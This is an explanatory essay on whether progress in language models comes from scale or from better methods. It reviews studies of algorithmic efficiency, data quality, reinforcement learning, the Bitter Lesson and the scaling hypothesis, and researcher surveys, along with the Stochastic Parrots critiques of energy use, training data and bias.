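Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They took a formula like Chinchilla's, let the effective number of parameters and tokens grow by a constant percentage each year, and fitted the growth rates to the models' losses on standard test texts. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. By this estimate, better methods had the same effect from 2014 to 2023 as increasing compute about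 22,000-fold. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also took particular pairs of models and divided the improvement from one to the other between scale and better methods. The apparent benefit of better methods depends on whether they are added before or after the extra compute, so the researchers averaged over the possible orders. From a 2012 network to GPT-3, larger models and more data accounted for 81% of the improvement and better methods for 19%. Across all the pairs, scale accounted for about 60% to 95%.

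These estimates are rough. No two models in the data differed in efficiency by close to 22,000 times. The newer models were also usually larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of new methods from the effect of size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated algorithmic progress from benchmark scores instead of loss and found rates that were higher than in earlier work but broadly consistent with it.

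### Methods that pay off at large scale

The figure of 22,000 is based on the assumption that better methods multiply compute by the same amount at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing modern techniques from small transformers one at a time. Most techniques were worth less than a doubling of compute. The researchers also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, and found that all the changes together were worth 7.9 times as much compute. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times. Even including other studies' estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixtures of experts, the total was less than 100 times.

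They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To see how this can happen, suppose that two designs start out equally efficient, but halving the avoidable loss takes 100 times as much compute with the old one and 50 times as much with the new one. After one halving, the new design is twice as efficient as the old one. After two it is four times as efficient, and after five, 32 times. This gain comes entirely from training larger models, without any improvement to the new design.

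Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, the typical compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers had the same effect as using 352 times as much compute, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 times, and the techniques that help equally at every size only 2.6 times. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360 times, and on a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from the two changes whose value grows with scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress in methods might be worth only about 20 times as much compute, less than the improvement in chips over a decade, so a lab that could afford only small models would have missed most of the benefit.

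The exact figures deserve little trust. The largest transformer in the study had 29 million parameters, which takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train at the Chinchilla ratio, so the curves extend about 100,000-fold beyond the experiments. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer is worth about 7 times as much compute even at 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper limit of 46. Since the two studies disagree this much about one well-known invention, estimates for the whole field can't be precise. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better established, because it appeared among the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained.

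It also makes the speed of algorithmic progress depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. A claim that methods improve threefold a year therefore means little unless it names the older method used for comparison.

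Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the problem is small if a company compares each model with the one before. In one invented example, a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3×10²⁵ in 2026. Last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. At 10²⁵ FLOP, though, the new methods do as well as the old ones do with 2.5×10²⁵, so they are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. Only the difference between 2.5 and 3.3 depends on the larger training run. Companies could measure this for their real models, but they haven't published the results.

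### Better data or better models?

Ho and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had found better text or learned to use text better. Patel and Han separated the two with an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model, then trained models on combinations of the datasets and recipes with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because losses wouldn't have been comparable between models trained on different kinds of text.

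Better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and better model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times as much compute, or 1.9-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues found a trend of about 2.7-fold a year. We would expect a slower rate if many methods help less in small models, but the two studies also measured different things.

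Patel and Han doubt that the result holds for large models. A small model can't store much information, so each piece of text has to be worth learning. A large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think that compute efficiency is the wrong way to judge many improvements in model design. Larger training runs can become unstable, run out of memory or become too slow to be practical. Much of the research on model design has gone into removing these problems so that developers can use more compute. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP shows little of this benefit, because small runs rarely have these problems.

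Other evidence suggests a smaller benefit from data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison by Li and colleagues, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. However, Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Developers also built some of the newer filters by checking which text made models perform better, so the gains could be smaller on tasks that differ from the usual benchmarks.

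### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Her examples are Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, which have 8 billion parameters each and outperform Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and BLOOM, with 176 billion. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as training models to follow instructions, letting them look things up, and training small models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation).

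The usual reply is that the small models saw far more text. The developers' figures for three of the models bear this out, and the rule of thumb from earlier gives their compute:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4×10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4×10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7×10²³ |

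Llama 3 8B outperformed BLOOM but took more compute to train, so that comparison shows only that parameter count is a poor measure of scale. The comparison with Falcon supports Hooker's case better, because Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute.

More training text doesn't fully explain Llama 3 8B's better performance, either. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an avoidable loss of 0.18 for BLOOM, 0.11 for Falcon and 0.20 for Llama 3 8B, so Llama 3 8B should have been the worst of the three. The formula may be unreliable for Llama 3 8B, which was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, and BLOOM's training text was split among 46 languages. Still, better data and post-training probably account for much of the difference, as Hooker says.

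But a newer small model can beat an older large one even if size still helps, so testing the effect of size requires comparing models of different sizes built with the same methods. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 alongside the small one, and the larger model was clearly better. Small models may also depend on large ones. Cohere trained Aya 23 partly on answers written by its model Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters. Copying an ability into a small model through distillation takes little compute, but someone has to train the large model first.

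Anthropic has since provided stronger evidence for the importance of methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes the figure, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that it includes post-training. Grok 4 took about five times that limit in 2025. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). One reply to backslashN suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, were exceptions and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

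Even so, Anthropic still needs compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, but he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A lab that runs thousands of experiments to find better methods may use more compute overall, even while using less on each finished model.

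### Equal loss, different ability

Comparing models with the same pretraining loss is another way to separate the effect of pretraining from what comes after it. If one model ends up more capable, the difference must come from post-training or from how the model uses compute when it answers. 机器之心 reports several such comparisons from Kaplan's post, scored on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

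| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The OpenAI and Anthropic losses aren't comparable.)

GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than GPT-4o or o3 but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Lorica attributes much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best score among models that don't reason at length rose by 6 points a year. At that pace, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years. Since the first reasoning models came out, the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

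The comparison doesn't show that a lower loss is worth little, since OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the training in long reasoning that o3 received. With that training, GPT-4.5 might have performed much better than o3. Extra pretraining and extra reinforcement learning may each make the other more valuable, but a comparison of four OpenAI models isn't enough to determine by how much.

A larger sample suggests that scaling up pretraining accounts for less than half of the recent progress in open models. Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models and found that, at a fixed loss, they improved about half as fast as the best open models did. The other half of the progress accompanied lower loss, which can come from better data and better designs as well as from scale.

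The timing of the speedups at OpenAI and Anthropic is also consistent with reinforcement learning having played a large role. nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning caused both speedups, and also argues against crediting coding agents with Anthropic's. If coding agents had added a second speedup to the one from reasoning, progress at the frontier should now be about four times as fast as before 2024. It is only about twice as fast, which makes more sense if Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. But the loss of Anthropic's models also fell between early 2025 and spring 2026, so better pretraining may have contributed, and the dates alone can't rule out some help from coding agents.

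### Reinforcement learning and reasoning use compute too

Progress in reasoning models is hard to attribute to methods or scale alone. Large-scale reinforcement learning was a new method, but it improved models by giving developers a productive new way to spend compute. As in pretraining, the returns can diminish, and Microsoft's log-linear recipe is an example.

Suppose a lab starts by using 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and each doubling adds two points to a score. Raising the share to 50% takes 5.6 doublings and adds about 11 points, while total training compute grows by only about half. Another 5.6 doublings would add another 11 points, but reinforcement learning would then use 25 times as much compute as pretraining, and total training compute would be 17 times what it was at the 50% share. The early gains add little to total compute because reinforcement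 learning starts from such a small amount. The LessWrong forecast that time horizons would return to their old pace rests on the same arithmetic. Better training tasks or algorithms could raise the points gained per doubling, which may be why that slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026.

Using more compute at inference can also improve a model's answers, but the total compute grows with use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute, though reasoning models use much more compute for each answer. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 6×10¹⁴ FLOP for a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2. Fewer than five billion such answers would use as much compute as Kimi K2's pretraining run. That is fewer than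 five answers for each of the more than one billion people who now use AI.

Long reasoning has one advantage over a larger model because developers can save it for hard questions, whereas a larger model usually costs more to run on every question.

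## Is scaling the best use of research effort?

The methods that benefit most from scale first had to be invented. Researchers disagree about how to divide money and talent between enlarging today's models and finding the next such method.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for relying on computing power is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use a lot of computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping and can hinder progress. Methods that can use more computation keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

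In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves beat the best human Go players. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that contained knowledge about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

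Sutton chose these cases in hindsight, from fields where relying on computation had already succeeded. A fair sample would include fields where it hasn't. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, give the example of business data kept in tables, on which methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* describes a more systematic study of 20 years of papers from a computer vision conference. The study found that the field had largely followed Sutton's principles, but it covers only one field, which was among Sutton's own examples. The lesson is also hard to refute because it is about the long run. Whenever methods with built-in knowledge do better, its defenders can reply that methods relying on computation will eventually overtake them.

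The cases are also better evidence for general methods than for larger models. Sutton names search and learning as the methods that seem to scale without limit, and the essay doesn't mention language models. In speech recognition, the statistical programs that won in the 1970s later lost to deep learning, so a lab that had only kept enlarging them would have lost too. Following the lesson means looking for methods that make good use of computation, which takes research.

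Sutton's explanation, that computing keeps getting cheaper, accounts for only part of the growth in training compute since then. Varoquaux and colleagues call it "partly incorrect" because developers have also been spending far more. By the Epoch AI figures given earlier, training compute has grown fivefold a year and its cost 3.5-fold, so cheaper computing contributed a factor of only about 1.4 a year. With constant budgets, compute would have grown about sixfold in five years instead of about 3,000-fold. The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that "brutal scaling" more or less made sense while Moore's law held, but will become unaffordable if it is the only way to get better models.

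### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern made the case for larger language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay written soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Gwern had expected the benefits of scale to fade by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3's loss stayed close to the forecast. The model could also pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which its developers had not designed it to do. Gwern concluded that many problems that seem to need clever designs disappear when a simple network is large enough and trains on enough varied data.

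The proposed explanation is that memorising works only up to a point. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, but the rule for carrying digits is the same for both. A small network trained on a few sums can do well by memorising them, but a large one trained on sums of every kind predicts them better, and more efficiently, if it learns to add.

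Gwern also answered the objection about cost, arguing that GPT-3 took an estimated $5 million to train and that a model 100 times larger would cost at most about 1% of what the Manhattan Project did. Gwern added that it is easier to make something efficient once it exists. This second argument has held up well, since developers have kept finding ways to get the same performance with less compute.

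The prediction that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful also came true. Gwern was wrong to doubt that many organisations would change their research strategy, let alone start an "arms race". A reply on LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that larger models would get better at sounding as if they were reasoning but remain weak at abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it." The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that prediction look badly wrong.

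The strongest form of the hypothesis, that simple networks and scale are enough, is harder to judge because developers changed their methods as they scaled. Nobody knows how well GPT-3's methods would have worked at today's size. Gwern also made a more modest prediction, that large pretrained models would become vital components of other systems, including ones that use reinforcement learning. That describes the reasoning models quite well.

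### What the focus on scale displaces

Varoquaux and colleagues accept that scale is sometimes useful, but object that it gets too much attention and other research too little. On many tasks, they find, performance improves little once models exceed a certain size. A model of about 1 gigabyte does well at outlining organs in medical scans, and a 0.7-gigabyte model does well at finding objects in photographs. In one study of epilepsy patients, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted seizures after surgery as well as deep learning did. A robot that can serve dishes relied on an image network with 11 million parameters; GPT-3 has about 16,000 times as many.

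These examples show that many useful problems don't need a large model. They are weaker evidence about general-purpose language models, because most involve one well-defined task and some involve little data. In Varoquaux and colleagues' own comparison, the text-understanding test required a model larger than 20 gigabytes. A small model may be better for a company with one well-defined task, but a company with a thousand different tasks may prefer one large model to building a thousand small ones.

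Their argument about the research community doesn't depend on where performance levels off. Conference reviewers ask for experiments on large models, and most university labs can't afford them. Researchers then need access to a company's computers, which gives them a reason not to study questions the company dislikes. Three large cloud companies supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, and young start-ups spend most of what they raise on cloud computing, so the money tends to return to cloud companies. These companies therefore profit from the belief that everyone needs more computing power.

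The amount of other research that scaling displaces depends on where its money and researchers would otherwise have gone. Most of the money a company spends on chips would not have gone to universities. Researchers are easier to redirect, and 19% of new computer science PhDs from US universities went into AI in 2021, up from 10% in 2010. Varoquaux and colleagues say the neglected subjects include how to measure a model's uncertainty, how to learn about cause and effect, and how to understand what a network is doing. Progress on any of these would also be useful for large models.

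*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) recommends that researchers compare every large model with a simpler one and report the compute, energy and memory it used. It also recommends that reviewers not ask for experiments more expensive than those already done. A drawback of limiting reviewers this way is that small experiments can understate the value of an idea that, like the transformer, helps mainly at large scale, and they could just as easily make a bad idea look good.

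### Models that are already good enough

In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), the computer scientist Colin Raffel suggests that language models may develop as passenger aircraft did. Planes got bigger and faster for decades, until Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s. Boeing's main project at the time was a supersonic airliner, but sixty years later most airliners still resemble the 747, because crossing the Atlantic in half the time wasn't worth the cost and noise.

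Raffel thinks current models are already good enough for many purposes. He describes a programmer who asked Fable, one of Anthropic's largest models, to fix a small visual fault in an app. The model built an elaborate system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. A weaker model with the right tools might have done better. People say some open models that run on home computers are now nearly as useful for coding as the best closed models of late 2025. Raffel would rather see researchers shrink good-enough models than build larger ones.

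Part of his argument is that the cost of training frontier models grows exponentially. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, the rate he cites, then in two years a model that is good enough today would take an eighth as much compute to train, without anyone building a larger one.

The comparison with aircraft is less convincing for work that current models can't do. A faster plane saves a passenger a few hours at most, whereas a model that makes fewer mistakes may finish a project that a weaker model would fail. As Raffel suggests, a model doesn't need to settle open conjectures in mathematics to provide a taco recipe, but some customers want a model that can settle them. Small models are also often trained on the outputs of large ones, so they would probably improve more slowly if everyone stopped building large models.

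### What do researchers think?

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The survey took place in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The paper reports the answers of 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Of these respondents, 73% worked in universities and 58% in the United States.

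Only 17% of the survey respondents who took a side agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the largest such error in the survey. On a separate question, 72% thought the field focused too much on scaling up models, and respondents underestimated how many others thought so.

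The word "any" makes the first statement so strong that someone who expected scale to solve nine out of ten important problems would have had to disagree. The statement also covers only techniques that existed in 2022, so the success of reasoning models doesn't show that the 83% were wrong. And 57% of respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term they had to define for themselves.

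A 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a survey of 475 people. According to van der Weij, 76% thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI, and 19% of the sample worked for companies. The Decoder reports that 67% came from universities. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% chose robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. "Current approaches" is also ambiguous, because by 2025 it could have meant pretraining alone or pretraining plus reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

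Both surveys are good evidence that enthusiasm for scaling was never as widespread among researchers as it seemed. This matters because a student who thinks half the field believes in scale alone may avoid other subjects for fear that nobody will value the work. They are much weaker evidence about whether scaling works, because most respondents were academics, who can't train the largest models and have reason to hope that other work matters more. Employees of AI companies have the opposite incentive. In the 2022 survey, 82% of academics but 58% of people in industry thought private firms had too much influence.

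### Calls for a different approach

Some of the best-known sceptics helped build the methods that companies are scaling. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then spent about five years scaling one of them. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, whereas nobody can promise that research will find anything. But in his view, scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", and there are now more companies than ideas. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

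Sutskever thinks the most basic problem is that models generalise far worse than people. A model can do very well on a hard test, yet introduce a second programming error while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. A teenager, by contrast, can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever thinks AI still lacks some principle of learning, but wouldn't say publicly what he thinks it is. Two days after *The Decoder* reported the interview, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to an update to *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

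Sutton's more basic objection, in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), is that language models learn to imitate people, who know about the world, instead of learning from the results of their own actions. The models can use huge amounts of computation, as the Bitter Lesson recommends, but they also take in huge amounts of human knowledge. Sutton expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them. When Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then train it by experience, Sutton replied that they could in principle, but that in practice people who start from human knowledge get attached to it and lose. He also said that the Bitter Lesson describes one period of history and needn't hold for the next 70 years, which makes it weaker support for his prediction too.

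Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed another alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His system would learn a model of how the world works, largely by watching it, and use that model to plan. It would predict a simplified description of what comes next, leaving out irrelevant or unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, whereas a language model predicts every token. The AAAI report's chapter on robots argues that watching isn't enough, because an agent has to act in the world to learn how to act in it.

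### What 2026 has shown

AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it on 20 November 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had announced an unexpectedly fast method for a central problem in logic in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input.

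These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out. They also support Patel's suggestion of starting with a language model and adding reinforcement learning. But Sutton had treated mathematics as a separate case in the interview, arguing that a system can check a proof by computation alone but has to learn from experience what happens in the physical world. The proofs don't test LeCun's proposal either, for much the same reason. The evidence against Sutton's forecast so far is that no system trained without human text has overtaken the leading language models, though he didn't say when one would.

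Sutskever's position has held up better. Models kept improving, as he said they would, and they still do worse on ordinary work than their test results suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. His doubt about a hundredfold increase is still untested, because an increase that large takes almost three years at a growth rate of fivefold a year.

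These results give a company with a large data centre a good reason to keep scaling and improving its methods, but they are a much weaker reason for everyone else to work on the same thing. A university group can't train a frontier model, and one more team making small changes to the usual recipe may add little when thousands of people already do that. The group may still find the next method worth scaling. Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the image network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64. He also agreed with Patel that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with much more compute. Small groups can come up with such ideas, but they may need a larger partner to find out which ones work.

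## What did the 2021 critics object to, and how have their objections fared?

Sutton and Sutskever criticise scaling because they think something else would make AI more capable. The best-known critics of 2021 asked instead whether ever larger language models were worth their drawbacks, and who would bear them. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) object to the energy and money the models use, to training text that nobody can fully examine, to research effort spent on beating tests, and to fluent output that readers mistake for something a person meant. They ask researchers to weigh these drawbacks and document their data before building anything, but don't call for a halt, and in 2023 they criticised the open letter that called for a pause.

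Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. The paper became famous before it came out, after Google managers told Gebru in November 2020 to retract it. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from each side. Gebru wrote that she had told the press and policy staff about the paper in advance and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments, but got no chance to discuss the objections to it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, wrote that the reviewers had received one day's notice instead of two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias.

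Gebru set conditions for staying at Google, including being told who had reviewed the paper. Dean said she had then resigned, while Gebru said the company had forced her out. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, signed the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The slides for Bender's later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), credit three more people who aren't named on the paper.

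### Energy and cost

The paper's most striking figure came from Emma Strubell and colleagues' *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), which estimated that producing one translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The estimate included neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs to find a good one.

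The estimate was far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, explain that the search had used small test models, whereas Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-sized ones. This made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. Google's chips and data centres were also more efficient than average, so the search actually emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate. Developers can also reuse the design that a search finds. Reusing this one later saved about 48 tonnes in training a single chatbot.

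Most of the team that made the correction, including Dean, worked at Google. Their paper appeared a month after the one by Bender and colleagues, who therefore couldn't have cited it. Strubell later complained on social media that Dean kept bringing up an old, irrelevant estimate while companies were deploying much larger models. Patterson and colleagues' own estimate for GPT-3 supports that complaint, because it is almost twice the mistaken one.

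| Training | Year | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, corrected | 2018 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| GShard (619 billion parameters) | 2020 | 24 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 2020 | 1,287 | 552 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 310,000 | 154,000 |

The figures for Grok 4 are Epoch AI's and rest on vague public statements by its developer, xAI. They are hard to reconcile with *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), which calculates that better models, chips and data centres had cut the emissions from one training task 747-fold in four years. Efficiency did keep improving, as Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 but only 240 times as much electricity. But developers used the electricity they saved, and much more, to train larger models.

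Even so, Grok 4's emissions were only about as much as 10,800 Americans cause in a year. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts all data centres at less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, with AI responsible for part of that. (The final run is also a minority of what a company spends on training, because experiments and abandoned models take several times as much compute.)

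Bender and colleagues expected that using models might eventually take more energy than training them. An ordinary chat prompt takes very little energy. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app, less than a television uses in nine seconds. That figure had fallen 33-fold in one year. They work for Google, but other estimates are similar. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) cites 0.34 Wh for an average query from OpenAI and 0.31 Wh for a median one from Microsoft Research.

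A typical query is becoming a poor guide to total electricity use, though. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, compared 134 published estimates and estimated that a short chat answer uses 0.34 Wh, an answer with long reasoning 4.7 Wh, and a task given to a coding agent 150 Wh. The last figure is the least certain, since it comes from one analyst's own usage logs and no company has published measurements. Training Grok 4 used as much electricity as 1.3 trillion median Gemini prompts or, if the agent figure is about right, two billion agent tasks. Bahi calculates that a billion people who each gave an agent ten tasks a day would use about as much power as all the world's data centres in 2026.

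The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% over the same period. The IEA expects total use by data centres to roughly double by 2030, to about 3% of global electricity demand.

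The critics also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, to suffer environmental harm from English language models when nobody was building such models for their own language, Dhivehi. The benefits have since spread more widely than the critics expected. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users by June 2026, and most people use free chatbots. But some of the harm does fall on people who had no say. When xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis to power the data centre that trained Grok 4, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

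The financial objection has become stronger. Bender and colleagues feared that costs would shut most researchers out, citing an estimate that a tiny gain in translation quality required $150,000 of computing. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million.

### Whose words are in the training text?

Bender and colleagues explain why even a collection of billions of web pages underrepresents many people. Older people and people in poorer countries use the internet less. GPT-2's developers gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in the United States 67% of Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Harassment drives some groups away from large sites, and a program that follows links is less likely to find the smaller sites they move to. Collecting more pages in the same way mostly adds text from the groups that already dominate.

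Filtering can then remove more of what the other groups wrote. GPT-3's developers trained a program to keep web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. The makers of another large collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex, so the filter removed pornography but also pages where gay people use some of them about themselves.

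Bender and colleagues had no measurements of this effect, but Jesse Dodge and colleagues published some later in 2021. The word filter had removed about 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, compared with 6% of those in white American English. Developers now often choose filters by how much they improve benchmark scores. This avoids crude word lists but gives developers no reason to keep a group's writing unless it improves those scores.

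The critics also worried that models would preserve old attitudes, because retraining would be too expensive to keep up with changes in language. Leading companies now release new models several times a year, so cost has been less of an obstacle than the critics expected. But new models still learn mostly from old text.

By 2021, researchers had firmly established that language models reproduce stereotypes. Later studies of whether larger models are more biased have had mixed results. "Beyond the Imitation Game", the 2022 paper that introduced the BIG-Bench benchmark, reported that social bias usually grew with model size when a question was ambiguous, but that a suitable prompt could reduce it. In 2023, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic found that models with at least 22 billion parameters could reduce their bias when told to avoid it, and that larger ones were generally better at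 this.

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of texts that differed in dialect and asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes. Larger models expressed less open prejudice against Black people but showed more of this hidden prejudice based on dialect.

Scale therefore hasn't removed bias, though it has made some of it easier to correct. Dean had a point about research on reducing bias, but a developer who tests only for open prejudice may think the problem is nearly solved when it isn't. Bender and colleagues had warned of a similar problem. An audit finds only the kinds of bias that someone thought to look for, and most audits start from American categories of race and gender.

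### Form and meaning

The paper's title comes from its claim about meaning. On this view, language consists of forms, such as written words, paired with meanings. Training text contains only the forms, so a model can learn which words go together but not what they mean. Bender and colleagues call such a model a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means random) because it joins words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". The output seems coherent because people automatically imagine a speaker with beliefs and intentions behind any text.

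Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, though it has never seen the things they describe. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

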